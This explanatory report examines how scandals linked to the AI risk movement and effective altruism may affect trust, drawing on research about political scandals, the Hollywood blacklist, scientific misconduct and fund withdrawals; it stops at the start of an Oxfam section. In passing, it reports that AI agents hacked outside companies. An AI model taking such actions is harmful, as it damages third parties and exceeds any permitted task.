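# How Scandals Tied to a Movement Change Public Trust in AI Risk Concerns

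## The AI risk movement, its scandals and the question of trust

AI risk advocates are people and groups who publicly warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. They include computer scientists, employees of AI companies, street campaigners and philanthropic funders. Since 2022, journalists and politicians have connected some of them with a convicted fraudster, with violent individuals, and with effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. EA donors fund a good deal of AI safety work. Because of these connections, advocates might lose trust, money, allies or influence over policy. The public might also become less worried about AI, but that is a separate effect and needs different evidence. Direct evidence on AI is thin on all these questions. Much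 of what researchers know about how blame spreads comes from 1950s Hollywood, the civil rights movement, climate protest, animal rights and charities.

### Who the advocates are

Academics and independent writers raised the alarm about AI well before AI companies did, according to the *FAQ* of the campaign group PauseAI. They included the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google to warn about the danger. By the end of that month people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had signed a public statement acknowledging it. PauseAI has an interest in this chronology because it counters the charge that companies invented the danger to advertise their products, but the dates are on public record.

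AI company staff now make up a sizeable part of the movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August 2026 that more than 1,300 AI workers had called for slower development. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown after AI agents hacked outside companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given similar warnings.

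The campaign groups are smaller and more vocal. PauseAI coordinates volunteers who protest peacefully and lobby politicians for an international halt to building the largest general-purpose AI systems until developers can do so safely and under democratic control. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI generally smarter than any human. It calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation. UnHerd (2026) compared its civil disobedience with that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasted it with safety advocates' older habit of working quietly through laboratories, think tanks and government.

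Coefficient Giving, a large funder with EA ties, was called Open Philanthropy until recently. It committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

Many advocates have no evident tie to EA. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026)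 also lists evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Some people who want AI stopped are openly hostile to effective altruism (EA). Williams (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the EA community has become too friendly with AI companies and too relaxed about handing the future to machines.

### Effective altruism and its ties to AI safety

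EA goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026) tells this history in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The name "effective altruism" dates from December 2011, when seventeen people voted to call a new umbrella organisation the Centre for Effective Altruism.

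In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes an intellectual project joined to a practical one. The intellectual project is to use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. The practical project is to act on the answer. MacAskill left out any duty to make sacrifices, partly so that people with very different moral views could take part. The definition doesn't require any particular view about AI.

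The community's interest in AI grew out of its search for neglected problems. MacAskill credits it with helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research in 2016, and with paying for bed nets that year to protect 6.5 million children from malaria. Scribner (2026) explains in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that AI was pushed further up the agenda by longtermists, who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI. Although the community funded warnings about AI, many of its members took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were building it.

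EA has no clear boundaries, which makes it harder to trace blame. MacAskill concedes that no official definition exists. Journalists at *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, yet neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. According to MacAskill, the Future of Life Institute formally endorsed the Centre's definition, so a determined critic could connect EA to a statement that Steve Bannon signed.

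### Scandal, stigma spillover and radical flanks

The sociologist Adut, in *On Scandal*, defines scandal as "the disruptive publicity of transgression". Publicity is as essential to this definition as wrongdoing. London society knew about Oscar Wilde's sexuality for years but celebrated him until the trials of 1895 made him an outcast. The wrongdoing need not be proved. Adut points to the Whitewater affair of the 1990s, in which unproved charges of property fraud against Bill and Hillary Clinton set off events that ended in a presidential impeachment. For a movement, a scandal is therefore publicised wrongdoing, actual or alleged, by a person or group that an audience connects with the movement. The fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time EA's most visible champion, is a clear example.

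Stigma spillover is the loss of trust or opportunity that innocent people suffer because of a connection with someone disgraced. During the anti-communist blacklist in Hollywood, artists who were not on the list saw their chances of work drop by 13% if they had earlier worked with someone who was, according to a summary by Stanford GSB (2010) of research by Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao. The drop appeared even when the shared job came before the list existed. *Single-actor scandal or multiple-actor scandal?* uses a similar phrase, "spillover scandal", for cases where publicity about one offender leads to publicity about others who did the same kind of thing. Those others are guilty themselves, as a second crypto donor would be if he too had stolen customers' money.

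A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its moderate groups. Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was one. A radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for the moderates that such a group causes. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the research group Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain's unpopular roadblocks with drawing so much attention to insulation that moderate groups gained ground. This example illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the roadblocks.

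Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, describe two ways extremists can affect support for moderates. Through assimilation, people see the moderates as more like the extremists and think worse of them. Through contrast, the moderates look reasonable compared with the extremists. Stop AI is more radical than PauseAI in its demand (a permanent ban instead of a pause) and in its tactics, because PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Whether Stop AI helps or hurts PauseAI depends on which effect is stronger.

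### Fraud, violence and acquaintance

Arguments about the movement's reputation tend to run together three kinds of link.

The first kind of scandal is misconduct by a member, such as Bankman-Fried's fraud. His fraud raises the questions of whether the community around him praised him too readily, failed to check him, or held ideas that gave him an excuse. It was not a protest against AI and did nothing to slow its development.

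Violence or disruption for the cause differs from other scandals because the person who commits it gives the movement's own message as the reason. Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that it attributed to a Stop AI activist, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Such cases raise the uncomfortable question of whether telling people that AI may kill everyone will lead a few of them to attack someone. Disruption also covers a wide range of acts, and a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office has little in common with arson.

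People can be linked by acquaintance or shared funding without anyone having done wrong. In September 2026 a political adviser to President Trump placed Amodei at the foundation of EA in a memo obtained by Curi and Caputo. The adviser based this partly on the fact that Daniela Amodei's husband had once led an AI safety philanthropy, and called these ties "The Anthropic knot". Contact can be an even weaker link. Anyone can join PauseAI's online chat server, so a person's presence there shows little more than that they found the link to it.

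An AI safety group that took a grant from Sam Bankman-Fried did not take part in his fraud, though a newspaper reader might not distinguish between receiving his money and being involved in the crime.

Most of the damaging associations come from five episodes:

- **November 2022:** FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board, some of whose members had EA ties, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days.
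- **From early 2025:** Reporters connected several killings in the United States with the "Zizians", a small group from the fringes of the community concerned with AI risk.
- **April 2026:** An attacker struck Altman's home.
- **September 2026:** US officials attacked effective altruism by name.

The board dispute and the September attacks do not fit the word "scandal" well. Dismissing a chief executive is not a crime, and only people who think the directors abused their position would call it a transgression. No new wrongdoing came to light in September 2026, when officials publicized an existing association.

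### Whose trust, and trust in what

"Public trust" can refer to the trust of at least four audiences. The general public answers opinion polls. Members and donors decide whether to stay and whether to give. Allied groups decide whether to sign a joint letter or share a platform. Policymakers decide whom to meet and which bills to support.

These audiences may react differently. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, one told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". Yet the same reporters describe AI safety as a bipartisan issue in Washington, so policymakers differ among themselves too. Coefficient Giving, meanwhile, was on its way to tripling its spending. It says it is moving quickly because it believes transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It is only one funder, with long-standing convictions,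 so its spending doesn't show that donors in general were unaffected by the attacks.

Critics can attack either the people who warn about AI or their claim that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, criticized the people when he said that EA and the push for AI safety come from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump rejected the claim itself, saying, "The whole thing is a hoax." Most people cannot check forecasts about AI themselves and have to rely on others, so distrust of the people giving the warning could well make the warning less convincing. But Williams distrusts EA and still wants superintelligence stopped, and those two views are consistent.

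Polls often measure either concern about AI risk or opinions of the movement, but not both. Forlini cites a *Politico* survey from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That figure is high for a message the president had just called a hoax, but it doesn't show what those people thought of effective altruists.

### What would show that a scandal changed anything

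A scandal lowered trust if trust is lower now than it would have been without the scandal. Nobody can observe what trust would have been, and a poll taken before the scandal is usually a poor substitute.

*Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, examines a stricter form of before-and-after comparison. Researchers take a single survey that was already under way when the news broke, and compare the people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after. The comparison is valid only if the interview date affects answers only through the event, and if the people reached early do not differ systematically from those reached late. The second condition fails if, for example, interviewers finish one region before starting the next.

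The first condition can fail in several ways. Something else may happen at the same time. If opinion was already drifting, almost any date chosen as a dividing line will seem to mark a change. A politically motivated source may time the release to do the most damage. Finally, a scandal sets off statements, denials and counter-attacks, and a poll measures their effects combined with those of the scandal itself.

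September 2026 has nearly all of these problems. Officials attacked EA while leading AI figures were calling for a slowdown, and shortly after AI agents hacked outside companies. The officials' attacks were deliberate and came before midterm elections. Forlini observes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown afterwards. That may well be true, but the hacks alone could explain it.

Even the stricter design produces many false positives. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none, on surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods produced false positives at more than twice the 5% rate that researchers normally accept.

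Experiments avoid the problem by creating the missing comparison. Simpson and colleagues gave 2,772 participants in two studies a description of a moderate animal rights or climate group. Everyone in a given study read the same description, but the researchers randomly varied which other group participants read about just before it, so any difference in support for the moderates must come from that other group. Neither study concerned AI, and the design is unrealistic in that participants read about the two groups minutes apart, which the researchers grant may favour contrast over assimilation.

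Records of what donors, allies and policymakers do are more useful than their opinions, provided there is a comparison group. The Hollywood research compared artists who had a blacklisted former colleague with artists who did not, in the same industry and the same years. An equivalent study for AI would track the grants, hiring and political access of safety organisations that had links to Bankman-Fried, and of similar organisations that had none, from well before November 2022 until well after it.

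## When people hold a group responsible for one member's wrongdoing

A scandal involving one member of a group can make the other members look worse (assimilation) or better (contrast), just as with radical and moderate activists. Research on which effect occurs has mostly looked at politicians, many of them German, and at restaurants, cars and charities. None of the experiments in this section concerned AI, so applying their results to AI risk advocates is an extrapolation.

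### Including or excluding the culprit

The usual explanation is the inclusion/exclusion model. According to *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians* (Bless and Schwarz, 1991), a person judging how trustworthy politicians are forms a rough picture of "politicians" on the spot. Some of the information in it always comes to mind, and some comes to mind only because of something recent, such as the morning news or the previous survey question. The person forms a standard to compare the picture with in the same way.

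Suppose a scandal has just reminded someone of a crooked politician, and they are asked to rate how honest politicians are. If they include him in their picture of the group, their rating falls, which is called assimilation. If they leave him out, he may become part of the standard they judge others by, making other politicians look more honest, which is called contrast. Both effects require the culprit to be more extreme than the other examples the person had in mind. Contrast also requires the person to be thinking about his honesty rather than an unrelated fact about him. Bless and Schwarz expected that asking people to estimate a disgraced politician's date of birth would bring him to mind without making anyone else look more honest.

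Whether people include the culprit in a category depends partly on how representative he seems and how wide the category is. "Politicians in general" is a wide category that includes a crooked politician. Another named politician is a category of one, so the culprit falls outside it. The model therefore predicts that a scandal will lower trust in politicians as a class but raise trust in individual politicians who were not involved.

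### The Barschel experiment

Bless and Schwarz tested this prediction on 32 students at the University of Mannheim who had no party preference. They first asked half of the students to name politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal somewhat like Watergate. The other half got that question only at the end. All the students rated the trustworthiness of West German politicians in general and of three well-known politicians who were not involved in the affair, on a scale from 1 to 11. Half rated politicians in general first, and the rest started with the three individuals.

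| What students rated | Average without a reminder of the scandal | Average after a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in general, asked first | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three named politicians, asked first | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Politicians in general, asked second | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Three named politicians, asked second | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The first two rows fit the model. The reminder lowered ratings of politicians in general by 1.6 points and raised ratings of the three individuals by 0.7. But the experiment was very small, with only eight students behind each average. The gain for the individuals narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p < .08), although the difference between the two effects easily met it (p < .008).

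In the lower rows, students seem to have based their second answer on their first. Those who had just rated three individuals favourably, with the scandal in mind, went on to rate politicians in general favourably too. This is a problem for pollsters because a survey could show that the same scandal had damaged trust in politicians or improved it, depending on the order of the questions.

Bless and Schwarz also considered when individuals would not benefit. People might see an innocent politician who resembles the culprits as another crook. One of the three had been involved in at least two earlier scandals, but the reminder affected his ratings no differently, perhaps because those scandals were milder. They also expected an unknown politician to suffer, since people who know nothing about him have to rely on their picture of politicians in general, which the scandal has already damaged.

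That last prediction matters for AI because most people have probably never heard of most AI safety researchers. Geoffrey Hinton might look good next to Sam Bankman-Fried, but an unfamiliar researcher whom a newspaper introduces as an effective altruist probably wouldn't.

### Later research on political scandals

In *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, Bless, Igou and colleagues again found that thinking of an untrustworthy politician lowered trust in politicians in general but raised trust in other individual politicians. Both effects weakened when the researchers prompted participants to think of additional relevant politicians.

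Assimilation looks less dependable in *Seen One, Seen 'Em All?*, in which Halmburger, Baumert and Rothmund report four experiments with 950 participants in Germany, using fake newspaper articles about invented politicians. In one experiment, 268 students read about either a state legislator suspected of charging private flights to parliament or a legislator's summer holiday. Those who read about the flights rated politicians in general lower, at an average of 1.75 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.38 for those who read about the holiday. Their trust in the political system was also lower, at 2.74 compared with 3.31.

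In two of the other experiments, participants also rated the offending politician, and the wider damage mostly disappeared. Trust in politicians in general averaged 1.87 after the scandal article and 2.15 after the harmless one, a difference small enough to be chance. The same was true of trust in the political system (2.59 against 2.78). Halmburger and colleagues suggest that people who have just read about a scandal want to express their disapproval, and that if the questionnaire asks only about politicians in general, they do so by rating that group lower. If so, some of what researchers have counted as assimilation results from which questions they asked. But these two experiments had only 139 and 122 participants, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

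It is also unclear how far the damage spreads. *The impact of political scandals on political support* (Maier, 2010) found that scandal coverage reduced support for politicians and parties but did not change trust in institutions or satisfaction with democracy. The student experiment on the flights, by contrast, found lower trust in the system.

The best evidence for contrast, where one group's scandal raises trust in another group, comes from Scotland. Larner, Johns and colleagues (2024) ran two survey experiments there on real scandals, reported in *Political Scandals and Vertical Contagion in Multilevel Systems*. In March 2022 they surveyed 1,250 people and reminded a random half of them about "Partygate", the gatherings at Downing Street that allegedly broke COVID-19 rules. The reminder lowered trust in UK ministers and civil servants to behave ethically, and raised trust in Scottish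 ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament by about as much. In May 2023 they repeated the experiment with 1,053 people and a scandal over the finances of the Scottish National Party, which governed Scotland. This time the reminder had little effect on trust in anyone, and trust in UK politicians did not rise.

Larner and colleagues think the results differed because many Scots already had a settled, low opinion of Westminster and a better, less fixed opinion of their own institutions. So a rival of a disgraced group can benefit from the disgrace only if the audience is willing to think well of the rival. If the same holds for AI, campaigners who openly reject effective altruism (EA) have a better chance of gaining from an EA scandal than groups that people think of as part of EA, but only with audiences that are open to them.

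*How political scandals affect the electorate* (2020) reports that, among supporters of a scandal-hit candidate, those who knew a lot about the scandal lost trust in other politicians. This spillover did not require people to think badly of the candidate. Well-informed sympathisers may therefore be among the people a scandal affects most, although Bless and Schwarz thought strong partisans could dismiss a culprit from their own party as untypical.

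All this research has common weaknesses. In *The Aftermath of Political Scandals*, von Sikorski (2018) reviewed 78 studies with more than 54,000 participants in total and found that 69% used student samples. Only ten studies followed the same people over time, so researchers know much more about immediate reactions than about reactions a year later. *Political scandals and meta-analyses* warns that researchers studying scandals and elections probably choose scandals they expect to have an effect, and may be less likely to publish when they find none. The true effects could well be smaller than the published ones.

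### Typical culprits and similar bystanders

Marketing researchers have studied the same problem among companies, where one brand's scandal can hurt its innocent competitors. In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, Roehm and Tybout (2006) ran three experiments and found that a scandal is more likely to damage the whole product category if the brand involved is typical of it, and more likely to damage a particular competitor if the two brands are similar. This fits the inclusion/exclusion model, since people find it hard to exclude a typical member from their impression of a group.

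Blame also seems to spread further when the culprit is less well known. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment in which participants learned of fictional disease outbreaks at real restaurant chains. An outbreak at a leading chain such as McDonald's made people reluctant to visit a direct competitor such as Wendy's, but had little effect on Carl's Jr. or Hardee's, which are less well known. An outbreak at one of the lesser-known chains hurt small and large competitors alike, and even Outback Steakhouse, which isn't a fast food restaurant. Perhaps people who know little about the culprit treat the outbreak as news about restaurants in general.

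Car recalls show that one company's problems can reduce a rival's sales. The American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017) describes a study in which a 1% rise in concerns about a rival model cost a car maker about $3.8 million a month in sales revenue. The damage was more likely when the cars came from the same country or shared a model name. Buyers might have sensible reasons to link the cars, such as shared suppliers, but coming from the same country is weak evidence that two cars share a defect.

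Being similar to an organization in a scandal doesn't always hurt a reputation. In 2015, customers at Chipotle restaurants in Seattle fell ill with E. coli. *On the tip of the brain* reports that when the outbreak was most prominent in people's minds, the reputations of some other restaurants in the area improved, but only Mexican restaurants near a Chipotle. If only similarity and distance mattered, those restaurants should have suffered most. The researchers attributed the difference to the cause of the crisis, which was a set of practices that distinguished Chipotle from the rest of the industry. People who thought of Chipotle probably thought of nearby Mexican restaurants too, and had reason to think them safer.

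### Shared labels and betrayal

People often disagree about whether someone belongs to a group, and a small prompt can change their answer. *Context effects in political judgement* describes two experiments, with 146 and 32 German students, on how thinking about a highly respected politician affected opinions of his party. Students rated the party more highly after a task that led them to include him in it. When they excluded him, the party looked worse by comparison. People are debating a similar classification when they argue over whether Bankman-Fried was a product of EA or a crypto trader who gave money to it.

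Distrust can spread from a wrongdoer to people who share only a nominal group identity with them. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Hsu and Myung, 2022) calls this "betrayal spillover" and reports six studies, some using economic games and others real donations to charity. Participants who had recently seen someone betray another's trust were less likely to trust a newcomer who belonged, even if only in name, to the betrayer's group. Their distrust did not extend to newcomers outside that group. The researchers attribute the effect to violated expectations, because people had expected the betrayer to behave well. A movement that asks for trust on moral grounds may therefore be more exposed than one from which people expect little, although the six studies did not test this directly.

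The shared identity can be as loose as a line of work. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, a traveller who has had a bad experience with the owner of one holiday rental is more likely to distrust the owner of the next. The two owners may never have met. By the same reasoning, distrust could spread through the label "AI safety researcher" to people who have never attended an EA event.

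### How much one fraud should change someone's mind

Some of this spillover is reasonable, because a member's conduct can be evidence about the group. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. The following example and its numbers are invented.

An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain movement screens its leaders badly. If it does, each leader has a 10% chance of committing fraud. If it screens them well, the chance is 2%. The observer knows of only one leader, and he turns out to be a fraudster. The probability that the movement screens badly is now:

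(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.020 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 56%

Now suppose the observer knows twenty leaders, and exactly one is a fraudster. The observer's starting odds that the screening is bad are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Fraud is five times as likely under bad screening as under good, so the one fraudster multiplies the odds by 5, to 1.25, or a probability of 56%, as before. But each leader is slightly more likely to be honest under good screening (98% against 90%), so each honest leader multiplies the odds by about 0.92, and nineteen multiply them by about 0.198. The odds are then roughly 0.25 again, and the probability is just under 20%, almost exactly where it began.

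Spillover from one member's wrongdoing to the whole group should be strongest when that member is the only one people know. Bless, Igou and colleagues found a similar pattern with politicians, where a single example had less effect when participants had more politicians in mind. However, an example's effect on a quick judgement isn't the same as careful weighing of evidence.

A fraud should still matter to people who know a movement well. Someone who already knew the nineteen honest leaders would have put the chance of bad screening at about 5% before the fraud came out, and the news quadruples that estimate to 20%. This is a rise of 15 percentage points, compared with 36 for the stranger.

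The 56% is correct only if the observer came across that leader for reasons unrelated to the fraud, and newspapers don't choose whom to cover that way. Suppose the movement has twenty leaders and a reader learns only that at least one of them committed fraud. This is 88% likely if the screening is bad, but it is also 33% likely if the screening is good, because any of the twenty could commit fraud. The reader should then put the probability of bad screening at about 40%, not 56%. A single headline is weaker evidence about a larger movement, because a large enough movement will almost certainly contain a fraudster however careful it is.

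### Fair inference and guilt by association

The calculation assumes that fraud is five times as likely where screening is bad. If fraud were equally likely either way, the observer would learn nothing about the screening from the news. Anyone who blames a group for a member's crime therefore needs a plausible link between the crime and something the members share, such as a lax board, a habit of trusting rich donors or a doctrine that excuses dishonesty. Bankman-Fried's fraud raised questions of this kind about the community around him. Having once attended the same conference as him is not evidence of such a link. The Chipotle customers seem to have drawn this distinction reasonably well, but the participants in the betrayal experiments probably didn't, since they distrusted newcomers over a merely nominal group membership.

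Guilt by association also happens when people apply a conclusion about a group at full strength to one person. In the invented example, the observer who knows only the fraudster now thinks the movement probably screens badly. Yet the chance that any other given leader would commit fraud rises only from 3.6% to 6.4%. Treating that leader as a probable criminal would be unfair, because the odds are still about fifteen to one that he is honest.

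Still, 6.4% is nearly double 3.6%, which can be enough to affect a decision. A donor choosing between two equally promising charities, one inside the movement and one outside, could sensibly pick the one outside. The leader of the other charity would then lose the grant even if the donor believed nothing false about him.

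## What happens to colleagues and similar organisations of a disgraced figure

Losing work, customers or donations harms a group, while a low rating on a questionnaire does not by itself. Researchers have looked for such losses among film artists, scientists, investment funds and charities. None of these studies concerned AI.

### Hollywood artists with a blacklisted co-worker

In the early 1950s, Hollywood shut out about 300 actors, writers and others suspected of communism. *Stained Red* (Pontikes, Negro and Rao, 2010) followed employment in American feature films from 1945 to 1960 and found an overall 13% drop in work for artists with a blacklisted former co-worker. The figures Stanford GSB gives for particular groups vary a good deal.

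| Artists with a blacklisted former co-worker | Fall in chances of finding work |
|---|---|
| All artists | 13% |
| Actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer | 20% |
| Artists who had appeared in a top-ten box-office film | 16% |
| Similar artists in less successful films | 10% |
| Oscar winners | 9% |

People choose their company, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an association from the effect of a person's own conduct. An employer who avoids a known communist's friends may be reacting to the friends' own suspected politics. To avoid this problem, the researchers looked at people whose co-workers were blacklisted only after they had made a film together, so nobody in the analysis had knowingly chosen a disgraced colleague.

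Left-wing artists may have sought each other out long before the blacklist existed, so an employer could still have learned something true about an artist from a colleague's exposure. This is less convincing as a full explanation because actors lost more work over a blacklisted writer than artists in general lost over a blacklisted co-worker, even though actors usually have little say in who writes the script. Employers may have cared more about writers because they held writers responsible for a film's political content.

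Colleagues lost work even if they had made only one film with the disgraced figure. Those from the biggest hits lost more work than those from less successful films. Having an Oscar reduced the loss somewhat, perhaps because employers can cite it as a judgement of quality.

Tan and Wang (2024), in *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression*, give some reason to doubt that the harm to co-workers was large. They compared 119 actors accused of communist ties with 953 similar actors who had appeared alongside them before 1950. If those costars also lost work because of the association, the comparison would understate the harm to the accused. To check for this, Tan and Wang separated costars who had worked once with an actor who was later accused from those who had done so several times. If stigma spread to costars, the repeat costars should have suffered more of it, and the accused should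 have fallen less far behind them. The accused fell about equally far behind both groups, relative to how much each group normally worked.

But if one shared film is enough to taint someone, as *Stained Red* reports, further films might add nothing, and this test would miss the stigma. Tan and Wang also included television and looked only at ties between actors, while the largest losses in the earlier study came from ties to writers. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, but Tan and Wang's results make the 13% less certain.

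*Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets* reports that as the stigma of the blacklist weakened, having worked with a blacklisted artist came to hurt a person's employment more than having been blacklisted. The paper suggests that employers become less biased against stigmatised people but are unaware of their remaining prejudice against those people's associates. An experiment on physical disability, another stigma that has been fading, found the same imbalance.

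### Former collaborators of fraudulent scientists

People often had only rumour to tell them whether a Hollywood writer was a communist. In American medical research, by contrast, the federal Office of Research Integrity investigates misconduct in work funded by the public health agencies. It publishes the names of those it finds guilty and what they did, so readers can tell a fraudster from a bystander.

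Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, examined 36 of these cases from 1993 to 2008, all involving corrected or retracted papers. They identified 856 scientists who had published with a guilty researcher in the five years before the official findings, and removed anyone who had worked on the papers named in the case. They also excluded every article co-written with the guilty researcher, because readers might have good reason to avoid those, which left only the work that uninvolved colleagues had done independently.

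The comparison group was 1,149 scientists who had collaborated with the holder of a similar grant, from the same institute and of about the same date and length, where no misconduct had come to light. The study then measured how citations per article changed in each group after the misconduct findings came out. Citations are a rough sign of trust, because a scientist who builds on a result is relying on it.

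The uninvolved collaborators' citations fell by 8–9% relative to the comparison group. These collaborators published as much as before, so the drop doesn't seem to come from demoralised people doing less work. The guilty scientists' citations per article fell by 39–48% in the main estimates, so the collaborators' drop was roughly a fifth as large.

Guilty scientists often stop publishing, and so stop citing their old colleagues, but this does not fully explain the drop in citations to those colleagues. Hussinger and Pellens made the deliberately extreme assumption that every paper a guilty scientist wrote, or would have written, cited everything the collaborator had ever published. The drop remained after they subtracted all those citations.

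The result has two weaknesses. Citations began to fall in the year before the official findings, which Hussinger and Pellens attribute to rumours during the investigation. That is plausible, since investigations take about half a year, but the early fall still makes the cause less certain. The result also depends on the method of counting citations. The main analysis counts all the citations each article had received by late 2014. When the researchers instead counted citations by the year they arrived, three of four statistical models showed little change and the fourth showed a fall of 9%. They describe their estimates as an upper limit, because holders of these prestigious grants are not typical scientists.

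### Reputation and closeness of the tie

Scientists with little reputation of their own lost the most citations. Citations fell by 34% among the quarter of collaborators who had been cited least before the scandal, by 20% in the next quarter, and by about 11% in the third, though that last figure is statistically weak. The most-cited quarter showed no significant fall. Readers can judge an established scientist by a long record, but the link with a fraudster may be one of the few things they know about a newcomer. Bless and Schwarz made a similar prediction about unknown politicians.

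Most of the damage to collaborators came from cases in which the guilty scientist was among the less-cited half. Similarly, in the restaurant experiment, an outbreak at a little-known chain hurt a wider range of competitors. The size of the scandal made no clear difference, whether the researchers measured it by the number of affected papers or by the prominence of the journals. But all 36 cases were serious enough for a formal finding of guilt, so the study can't show whether a minor lapse would do less harm than a major fraud.

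The evidence is mixed on whether people with closer ties to a disgraced figure lose more. Earlier research cited by Hussinger and Pellens found that co-authors of scientists guilty of misconduct later published significantly less. The more distant collaborators in Hussinger and Pellens's own study kept publishing and lost only citations. This fits the idea that closer ties bring larger losses, although the two groups come from different studies. In Hollywood, by contrast, one shared film was enough to bring a loss, and the colleague's occupation seems to have mattered more than how well the two knew each other.

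Close colleagues may also be the first to withdraw. *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* covers 210 American scientists publicly accused of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Other scientists cited the accused scientists' earlier articles less than other articles in the same journal issues. Those closest to the accused in the network of co-authors cut their citations most, especially the men. Perhaps they had the most to lose from the association, heard of the allegations first, or were the angriest.

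*Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets* proposes that how much stigma a disgraced manager's employees face depends on whether the misconduct was professional or personal. For example, an accountant may face more suspicion if their boss falsified the books than if their boss had an affair.

### Savers who left innocent Swedish funds

A company can suffer without any tie to the culprit. Skandia was one of Sweden's oldest and most respected financial groups until a string of scandals broke in 2002. INSEAD Knowledge's *On the loss of legitimacy and contagion of scandals* describes the scandals and a study by Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve (2009) of what happened to other Swedish investment funds.

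The trouble began when Skandia sold its asset management business to a Norwegian bank for about $320 million. The sale was legal, but many Swedes thought it unfair to policyholders that the money went to the parent company. An estimated two-thirds of the business's value came from long-term contracts to invest the savings behind customers' insurance policies and pensions. Newspapers then reported that senior staff had received illegal bonuses of at least $20 million, that managers' relatives had rented company flats cheaply in central Stockholm, and that executives had renovated their homes at Skandia's expense.

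Customers also withdrew money from other fund companies, and they withdrew more from those that most resembled Skandia in organisation or line of business. Withdrawals were largest when the media were paying most attention to Skandia. Money moved from funds run by subsidiaries of Swedish insurance companies, which had the same structure as Skandia, to independent fund managers and subsidiaries of foreign firms. The scandal therefore helped some competitors, much as Partygate raised trust in Scottish politicians.

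The savers had some reason to worry. The first Skandia scandal suggested that an insurance group might profit at the expense of the people whose savings it managed, and any other insurer that owned a fund manager had a similar opportunity. But the researchers found no evidence that the funds with large Skandia-related outflows earned lower returns. Some savers who left when the coverage was at its worst missed a later period of above-average returns.

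The Swedish case suggests that formal independence may not protect an organisation within a movement. An AI safety charity that never took money from a disgraced donor might still lose supporters if it has the same kind of board, fundraising style and vocabulary as the charities that did. It is unknown whether donors to such charities behave like the Swedish savers, who were protecting their own pensions and so had a stronger motive than most donors have.

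### The Oxfam scandal and trust in other charities

Charities depend on trust even more than investment funds do, because donors rarely see what their money buys. In February 2018 *The Times* of London reported that staff of Oxfam Great Britain had paid for sex in Haiti, where they were working after the 2010 earthquake. The story made news around the world and raised fears that donors would turn against aid charities in general.

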